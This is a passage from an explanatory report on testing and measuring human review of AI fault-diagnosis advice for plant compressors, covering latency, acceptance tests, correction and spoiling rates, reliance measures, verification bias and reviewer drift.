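Automatic action also depends on the slowest responses. In the charging-station tests, the slowest 1% of first tokens took more than 78 milliseconds at the edge and more than 890 in the cloud. An AI that checks a compressor every second would average 36 such responses an hour. Vyas and colleagues conclude that the time limit should depend on the process. Supervisory decisions that can wait tens of seconds can use a cloud model, fast control loops need a local one, and a plant that must react within milliseconds should not wait for a language model.

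A stronger reason to run the AI locally is that networks fail. Cherifi multiplies availabilities of 99.9% for the cloud service, 92% for the network and 99.7% for the local device, for an overall availability of 91.6%. The system would be unavailable for about two hours a day, compared with about four minutes for the local device alone. The network figure comes from places with poor reception, such as underground car parks. A wired plant should do much better, though an offshore platform might not.

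Local AI solves only part of this problem if the reviewer is off site. When the connection fails, the vibration specialist can no longer see the data, so the plant needs either someone on site who can make the decision or a default action that does not depend on an answer.

### What students cannot show about a night shift

In the formaldehyde plant experiment, every scenario contained a fault, and the hardest one lasted 18 minutes. The students had trained shortly beforehand and knew a fault was coming. An operator on shift at four in the morning may not have seen a real fault for weeks. If five shift teams share the compressor fleet's 60 real faults a year, each team sees about one a month, along with more than two false recommendations.

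The students probably noticed faults faster than operators would on a quiet night. They may also have been worse at diagnosing them, because they had spent less than an hour with a plant that an operator would have known for years. These two errors work in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from the experiment which is larger. An early warning from the AI might help more at night, when nobody is watching the trend, but a tired operator may also be quicker to accept a wrong warning.

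A more realistic exercise would put a working operator in a simulator for an eight-hour night shift, with one fault at an unannounced time. Each session would take about 27 times as long as the 18-minute scenario and produce only one response to a fault, which may explain why researchers prefer the shorter scenario.

Evidence from real workplaces is also thin. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026), a survey of published research, concludes that theoretical models of human involvement have significantly outpaced validation in the field. Here it relies on an earlier review of 60 papers, supplemented by interviews with industrial experts, which found systematic differences between how researchers describe trust, oversight and control and how those experts experience them. The survey mainly concerns sensors that monitor workers and software that schedules their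 tasks. It leaves out unpublished company systems, so some suppliers may have field results it does not cover.

Pereira and colleagues also criticise planning models that assume people always work at the same speed. The calculations for the reviewer's queue rely on the same assumption. If a tired reviewer needs 12 minutes per case instead of 10, the average time to a decision on a quiet shift rises from 20 to 30 minutes.

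The technology for measuring reviewers' tiredness directly is not ready for use in plants. In one study the survey describes, wearable sensors predicted the physical fatigue of 43 workers in a real factory, but models trained on one demographic group did much worse on others. For mental workload, which matters more for reviewers, the survey cites a 2025 review that found no method that was reliable across different workplaces. Comparing reviewers' decisions by time of day and hours worked would be more practical.

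### An acceptance test for the compressor

Before anyone acts on the AI's advice, the plant can test the model and the hardware in six steps. The early steps are quick and cheap, and finding a failure in one of them can save months of work on the last step.

Testing begins by replaying the plant's own data on the computer that will run the AI. The recordings should include known faults, long healthy periods, start-ups and low loads, all from machines not used in training. Engineers then compare the compressed model's answers with the original's case by case, because two models can be equally accurate but make different errors. Vyas and colleagues recommend repeating such a replay after every model update. They would judge a proposed action by whether it passes the plant's automatic checks, since answers worded differently can recommend the same action. They also expect updates to break the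 output format more often than the model's reasoning.

The second step is to measure the typical and worst-case time from the sensor to the operator's screen. During the test, the device should be as hot and as busy as it will ever be, and at its final power setting, because many edge computers run more slowly at lower power. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one response in a hundred is late, the plant needs 299 consecutive on-time responses.

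The next test is to disconnect the network, because some "local" systems turn out to depend on it. *An Agentic Framework for Rapid Deployment of Edge AI Solutions* (Martinez-Gil, Pichler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a cream cheese factory that makes its predictions on small local devices but requests explanations from an external language model. Without a connection, operators would still see that a batch was faulty but would get no new explanation of why. Engineers should also check what happens after they reconnect the network. If the system then delivers an hour-old recommendation to stop, the screen must show how old the recommendation is.

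In the fourth step, engineers disconnect one vibration probe, then freeze its reading at a normal value, then add a constant error. The frozen reading is the hardest test because, unlike a missing signal, it looks like data from a healthy machine. The AI should lower its confidence or report that it cannot make a diagnosis. If it still reports a healthy bearing with 95% confidence, the plant needs a separate check on the probe.

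Engineers can then use the results of the earlier steps to recheck whether the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. When the AI is about 90% confident, about 90% of its diagnoses should be right. This check needs a fair number of cases, since 90 right answers out of 100 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 82% to 95%. The plant should also count how many cases would go to the reviewer before and after compression, and make sure the reviewer can handle them.

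The last step is shadow mode, in which the AI runs on live data and the plant records its advice but lets no one act on it. At 200 recommended stops a year, three months would give about 50 recommendations, 15 of them for real faults. That period would cover nights and weekends but only one season, so a plant with hot summers should run the trial in summer. Shadow mode cannot test the reviewers, because they don't see the advice.

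## Measuring the effect of review on a running plant

Once people begin to act on the AI's advice, the plant can measure what their review adds. Published results are a poor substitute for the plant's own measurements. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

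Control systems already log much of the data a plant needs to measure the effect of review. Amazu and colleagues note that companies rarely analyse the manual interventions in these logs. One gas producer had recorded its data in a way that made it hard to extract any measure of operators' behaviour. A plant should therefore decide what to record before the review begins.

### One record for each case

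Each case needs five times. The table shows them for one recommendation to stop the invented compressor at night.

| Event | Time | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The AI makes its recommendation | 02:14 | |
| The recommendation appears on the screen | 02:15 | 1 |
| The operator opens it | 02:24 | 9 |
| The operator decides to stop | 02:32 | 8 |
| The shutdown begins | 02:37 | 5 |

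The last five minutes were spent preparing an orderly shutdown, which the plant would have needed anyway, so the review delay is 18 minutes. For ten of those minutes, nobody was looking at the case. A louder signal or a shorter queue might reduce that wait, but telling the operator to decide faster would not. All five times must come from synchronised clocks, because if the AI computer's clock is two minutes slow, every measured delay will be two minutes too long.

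The record also needs the AI's advice exactly as it stood before the review, with its probability and the model version. Some software revises its advice when new readings arrive, so if the log keeps only the latest advice, the AI may appear to have agreed with the reviewer from the start. The reviewer adds a decision and a short reason, whether they accept or reject the advice.

The last entry is the machine's condition at a later inspection, with the date. Most old bearings show some wear, so an inspector who wants to justify a stop will probably find a reason. Inspectors should therefore judge the machine against written criteria before they read the AI's diagnosis.

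### Four results to calculate

The first two measures are the correction rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and the spoiling rate, which is the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects. A recommendation to stop a machine is wrong if the machine is healthy. The compressors' reviewer rejects 112 of 140 wrong stop recommendations, a correction rate of 80%, and 6 of 60 right ones, a spoiling rate of 10%. The plant should report the two rates separately because each spoiled recommendation loses eleven times as much as a correction gains.

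To measure delay, the plant needs both the median, which half of the cases exceed, and the 95th percentile, which only one case in twenty exceeds. Suppose nine reviews in ten take 10 minutes and the tenth takes three hours. The median is only 10 minutes, but at a failure rate of 0.1 per hour, waiting costs €1.2 million a year, and nearly two-thirds of that comes from the three-hour reviews. Cutting those to one hour would save more than twice as much as cutting the 10-minute reviews to five.

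The third result is the share of cases the reviewer has not decided by the deadline. A case counts as late even if the reviewer later agrees with the default action, because that action has already taken effect.

Net cost per case combines the other results. For the compressors, it is €50,000 per recommendation without review and about €42,200 with a 15-minute review, a saving of €7,800. The reviewer's wages hardly matter, since ten minutes of work might cost €15. The plant should use standard costs for a stop and a missed fault rather than that year's bills, because a single €600,000 failure changes the average of 200 cases by €3,000, more than a third of the saving.

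### What the published measures of reliance add

Researchers who study appropriate reliance usually ask people for their own answer first, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used this method. A plant can use it for vibration diagnoses because there is time for both steps. The next table shows invented results for 200 diagnoses made this way by the compressor's specialist with the 83% accurate AI.

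| Specialist's first diagnosis | AI's diagnosis | Cases | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 140 | 140 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong (same fault) | 14 | 1 | 13 |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for several measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's, here 178 of 200, or 89%. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer, here 25 of 46, or 54%. Neither shows whether the person was right to agree. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the same point about the weight of advice, which measures how far someone moves a numerical estimate towards the AI's.

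Two other measures do take correctness into account:

*relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right one ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI right*

*relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the AI wrong*

The specialist scores 18 ÷ 26, or 69%, on the first and 13 ÷ 20, or 65%, on the second. These measures help explain the specialist's correction rate, which was 14 of the AI's 34 errors, or 41%. The specialist had the right answer in only 20 of those 34 cases before seeing the AI's advice, and gave up seven of the 20 after seeing it. Better evidence or training could raise the number of right first answers, while presenting the advice differently might help the specialist keep them. The correction rate alone would not show which of the two the plant needs.

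Both measures are necessary because one can improve while the other worsens. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based ones, but lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0 to 24.6% (95% interval) compared with no explanation. A combined score can hide such a problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, yet people overruled wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%).

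Papers define under-reliance and over-reliance differently. Raees and Papangelis describe a "traditional view", used in ten of the experiments, that is based only on the final answer. Under-reliance is then the same as the spoiling rate, and over-reliance is 100% minus the correction rate. Other papers use the terms only for cases where the person and the AI first disagreed. A "dominance view", used in two experiments, also covers cases where both started with the same answer. It would count the one diagnosis in the table where the specialist and the AI were both wrong at first but the final answer was right, perhaps because a technician took another reading.

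Writing down a first diagnosis takes time, so a plant might ask the specialist for one in a random fifth of the cases. It can also show the specialist a few old cases twice, some months apart and without advice. Kim used such repeats with language models, and people are not perfectly consistent either. If the specialist changes 5% of right diagnoses on a second look without advice, a 5% spoiling rate may not be due to the AI's advice.

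Questionnaires about trust cannot replace these counts. According to Raees and Papangelis, people may express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

### Machines left running

When the reviewer approves a stop, technicians open the machine and see whether the stop was necessary. When the reviewer rejects one, the machine keeps running, and the plant's staff learn its condition only if it fails or someone inspects it later. This uneven checking causes an error that medical statisticians call verification bias.

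The compressor example shows how inspected cases can mislead. Technicians inspect the 82 machines that the reviewer stops and find real faults in 54 of them, or 66%. Only 30% of the AI's recommendations concerned real faults, so review appears very successful. But the reviewer also rejected six recommendations that concerned real faults, and those machines are not among the 82. Because technicians inspect only the machines that the reviewer stops, the spoiling rate among inspected machines is zero whatever the reviewer does.

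Waiting for failures helps if faults develop quickly. If faults lead to failure at a rate of 0.1 per hour, 91% of the rejected faults will have caused a failure within a day. At 0.001 per hour, only about half will have done so after 30 days. A monthly report would then show three missed faults instead of six, and a spoiling rate of 5% instead of 10%. If planned maintenance comes first, the failure may never happen. The overhaul crew can record the bearing's condition, but wear found two months later may have developed after the decision.

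If a plant counts machines of unknown condition as healthy, the reviewer looks better than they are. The plant should record these machines separately as "unknown" and then find out the condition of some of them.

### Five ways to learn more

| Method | What it can show | Main gap or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | How the AI's advice compares with what operators do without it | Nobody reviews any advice |
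| Known cases in a simulator | Correction and spoiling rates | Reviewers know it is an exercise |
| Inspecting a random sample of rejected recommendations | How many real faults the reviewer rejects | Inspections may interrupt production |
| Assigning review depth at random | Whether a deeper review causes better decisions | Some cases get the weaker review |
| Introducing review unit by unit | The effect on stops, delay and cost | Other changes happen at the same time |

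In shadow mode, operators make decisions as usual, so the plant can measure how accurate they are without the AI. It will need that figure later to judge whether operators and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. The plant can't observe the results of stops that only the AI recommends, because nobody stops a machine on the AI's advice alone.

Testing reviewers in a simulator avoids the problem of missing outcomes because engineers choose past cases whose cause they know. Wrong advice should be about as common as in live use, since reviewers who see it in every second case will become unusually suspicious. If ten reviewers each diagnose 20 cases and the AI is wrong in 34 of the 200, a measured correction rate of 41% has a 95% interval of 26% to 58%. The false recommendations must stay in the simulator because another operator might act on one in the live queue.

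Inspecting a sample of rejected recommendations is the most direct way to find missed faults. Suppose the company stops a random 30 of the 118 compressors that the reviewer would have left running, and inspects them immediately. About 28 or 29 of these stops will be unnecessary and cost €50,000 each, but finding one or two real faults early saves more than half of that money, so the net cost is around €0.6 million. If technicians find two faults, the best estimate for all 118 machines is eight, but the 95% interval is two to 23.

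With a cheaper inspection, the company can check more machines. For example, a technician can check a running machine with a handheld instrument and take an oil sample. If this inspection finds only 80% of real faults, the company divides the number found by 0.8 to estimate the total. The company must choose the machines at random, because technicians who pick the ones that worry them will find more faults per machine than the plant average.

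Randomly assigning cases to lighter or deeper review gives the strongest evidence of whether review depth itself makes a difference. This method suits low-hazard decisions, such as choosing a date for routine maintenance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 85% to 90%, the plant needs about 680 cases at each depth. At three cases an hour, this takes 19 days, plus the time until the outcomes are known.

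The plant should assign each whole shift to one depth of review. If it assigned cases individually, a ten-minute review of one case would delay the quick approvals behind it and make them look slower than they are. Cases on the same shift share a reviewer and working conditions, so the plant needs more cases than it would with individual assignment.

The plant should not randomly assign weaker review to safety-related stops. It can instead introduce the new review arrangement in a few units at a time, in random order, and compare them with the units still waiting. The comparison shows whether a change came from the review or from something that affected every unit, such as a hot summer.

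Failures are usually too rare to compare between units with and without review. If the units with review had ten failures in a year and the same number of units without it had six, the true ratio of their failure rates could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5.6. Unnecessary stops and delays are common enough to measure this way. The spoiling rate has to come from inspections or the simulator.

### What 60 faults can prove

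Even if every outcome is known, a year of data may not be enough to show whether the review is worthwhile. If the compressors' reviewer confirms 54 of 60 real faults, the measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 95%. The table keeps the number of unnecessary stops at 28 and ignores delay.

| Share of real faults confirmed | Missed faults | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
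| 80% | 12 | €11.0 million |
| 90% | 6 | €7.7 million |
| 95% | 3 | €6.1 million |
| No review, obey every recommendation | 0 | €10.0 million |

At the low end, the review costs €1.0 million more than following every recommendation. At the high end, it saves €3.9 million.

The rate at which the reviewer rejects false recommendations affects the annual cost much less. Rejecting 112 of 140 gives an interval of 73% to 86%, and the cost falls only from €8.2 million to €7.3 million across that interval. The company should therefore spend most of its measurement budget on real faults and how the reviewer handles them.

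The review breaks even when the reviewer confirms 83% of real faults. If the reviewer keeps confirming 90%, the company needs about 120 faults, or two years of data, before the lower end of the interval rises above 83%. With a 15-minute delay, the break-even rate is 85%, and the company needs about 205 faults, or nearly three and a half years of data. The supplier will probably have updated the AI several times by then.

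So the company has to decide before it has proof. Its best estimate favours the review, and it can limit the loss if that estimate is wrong. An eleventh missed fault within a year would make that year more expensive than one without review. The company could agree in advance to suspend the review at that point, or much earlier if its safety limit requires. Meanwhile, it could test whether the reviewer recognises another 60 known faults in the simulator, but it should analyse these separately from the live cases.

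### What operators' actions can predict

Ordinary logs might show that an operator is in trouble before the outcome is known. In the formaldehyde plant experiment, Amazu and colleagues tried to predict from the simulator's logs which attempts would fail. Their best model, a Bayesian network, classified 89.5% of attempts correctly. It identified 78% of the failures and wrongly predicted failure in about 6% of the successes.

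| Logged information | Information about failure (higher is more) |
|---|---|
| Number of alarms | 0.26 |
| Scenario | 0.20 |
| Alarms acknowledged | 0.08 |
| Displays opened | 0.05 |
| Response time | 0.04 |
| Group (type of support) | 0.01 |
| Reaction time | None found |

The accuracy is less impressive compared with simple guesses. Always predicting success would be right about 72% of the time. Predicting failure in every alarm flood and success otherwise would be right about 82% of the time, judging by the model's own success rates. The operators' behaviour and the number of alarms together added only about seven points to that.

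Some of these predictions also come too late to be useful, because the model used totals for the whole scenario. A plant going out of control also produces more alarms. In the flood, "response time" meant how long the plant stayed stable, which is almost the outcome itself. The random splits between training and test data could also have put the same person's attempts in both sets.

Reaction time, the time taken to switch to manual control, did not predict success. The AI cut it by about three minutes in the easier scenarios, so a plant that judged its AI by reaction time alone would report a large improvement even if operators succeeded no more often.

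The number of displays opened is also easy to misread. In Amazu and colleagues' first logistic regression, people who opened more displays failed less often, other things being equal, although the researchers had expected that opening many displays could be a sign of poor situation awareness. If managers took it as a bad sign and discouraged it, they could stop operators from checking the plant.

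Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, used data from the same project to make a prediction every second. Their hidden Markov model infers an unseen state, such as "heading for failure", from a sequence of readings and actions. They report 95.8% accuracy in the alarm flood, with warnings well before the failure. Such warnings would be more useful to a supervisor than totals at the end, but the experiment had only 47 participants. A plant would have to test the model on operators whose data was not used to build it.

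A larger share of warnings would also be false in a plant, because failures are rarer there. If one upset in a hundred ended in failure, only about one in eight of the Bayesian network's warnings would be correct. That may be good enough for sending a colleague to help, since helping takes little effort, but it is too weak a basis for judging an operator or taking control away from them.

### Updates, fading skills and approval by habit

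A review that works in its first year may stop working even if the procedure stays the same. Gaube and colleagues list model drift, a change in the AI's accuracy over time, as a challenge for human oversight. A person who reviews one case at a time is unlikely to notice the drift.

Updates change the AI more abruptly. If the supplier replaces the 83% accurate diagnostic model with the 95% accurate one in July, the same review helps in the first half of the year and does harm in the second. The average effect over the year is close to zero, which hides both. A plant should therefore record results separately for each major version.

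The company can detect some changes in the reviewer's performance sooner than others. If the reviewer went from rejecting 80% of false stop recommendations to rejecting 60%, the 35 false recommendations in an average quarter would usually be enough to show the drop. If the share of real faults missed doubled from 10% to 20%, the company would see about three missed faults in a quarter instead of one or two, and that difference could easily be chance.

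People may also lose the ability to diagnose faults on their own. Amazu and colleagues describe the risk that operators who have left the work to automation for long periods are suddenly needed when it fails. This decline may not show in reviewed cases while the AI is usually right. Raees and Papangelis find that researchers have hardly studied how reliance develops over time, so plants have no reliable published figure for how quickly the decline happens.

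The plant can check whether reviewers are getting worse at diagnosing faults without the AI by having them diagnose some known cases unaided every quarter. If ten reviewers each do five cases, the 50 results may reveal a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60%, but not a fall from 80% to 75%. The cases also give reviewers practice, which measuring accuracy from the logs would not.

Review records can show signs that people are approving by habit. If checking the second vibration reading takes two minutes, a reviewer who approves a stop eight seconds after opening it has not checked that reading. Other signs are a rising share of approvals, the same reason copied into every record, and evidence screens that nobody opens. These signs are not proof. An experienced reviewer may recognise an obvious fault in seconds, and one who knows that reviews are timed may leave the case open for two minutes without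 checking the reading.

Simulator cases in which the AI's advice is known to be wrong can show whether a reviewer is fast because of expertise or habit. A fast reviewer who still corrects 40% of the AI's errors in these cases is probably efficient. If the correction rate has dropped to 15% while unaided accuracy is unchanged, the reviewer still has the skill but has stopped using it, and the plant should change how the review works. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, among the methods that improved reliance in experiments.

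### What each result calls for

The plant should decide how it will respond to each possible result before it sees the data, because a team that has just paid for a review stage will find reasons to keep it.

| Result | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions are better than the AI's and the reviewer's alone, and the saving exceeds the cost of delay | Keep | Nine in ten real faults confirmed, with a 15-minute delay |
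| Review helps with some cases and harms others | Narrow | Stop at once if the AI's probability of a real fault is above about 42% |
| Wrong advice gets through, and there is time to spare | Deepen | Add a handheld reading before the vibration specialist decides |
| Decisions are good but late | Speed up | Put stop recommendations first in the queue |
| Decisions are worse than the AI's even without delay, and a deeper review has not helped | Remove | More than ten missed faults a year, with 28 unnecessary stops |
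| The interval includes both a gain and a loss | Keep measuring, with a limit on losses | 54 of 60 real faults confirmed |

The company's safety limit comes before any of these, even if the review saves money.

A review that is both late and inaccurate is harder to fix than one that is only late or only inaccurate, because a deeper check takes longer and a faster one usually catches less. The best first step is to review fewer cases, which shortens the queue and gives the reviewer more time for each case.

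A plant that removes the approval step still needs people who can diagnose a fault. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effective oversight. From least to most demanding, they are taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and performing better together than either could alone. A reviewer who no longer improves on a very accurate AI may still be the only person who can run the compressor safely when the AI's computer breaks down. The plant would then need to keep the audits and the unaided practice cases, even though nobody approves individual recommendations.
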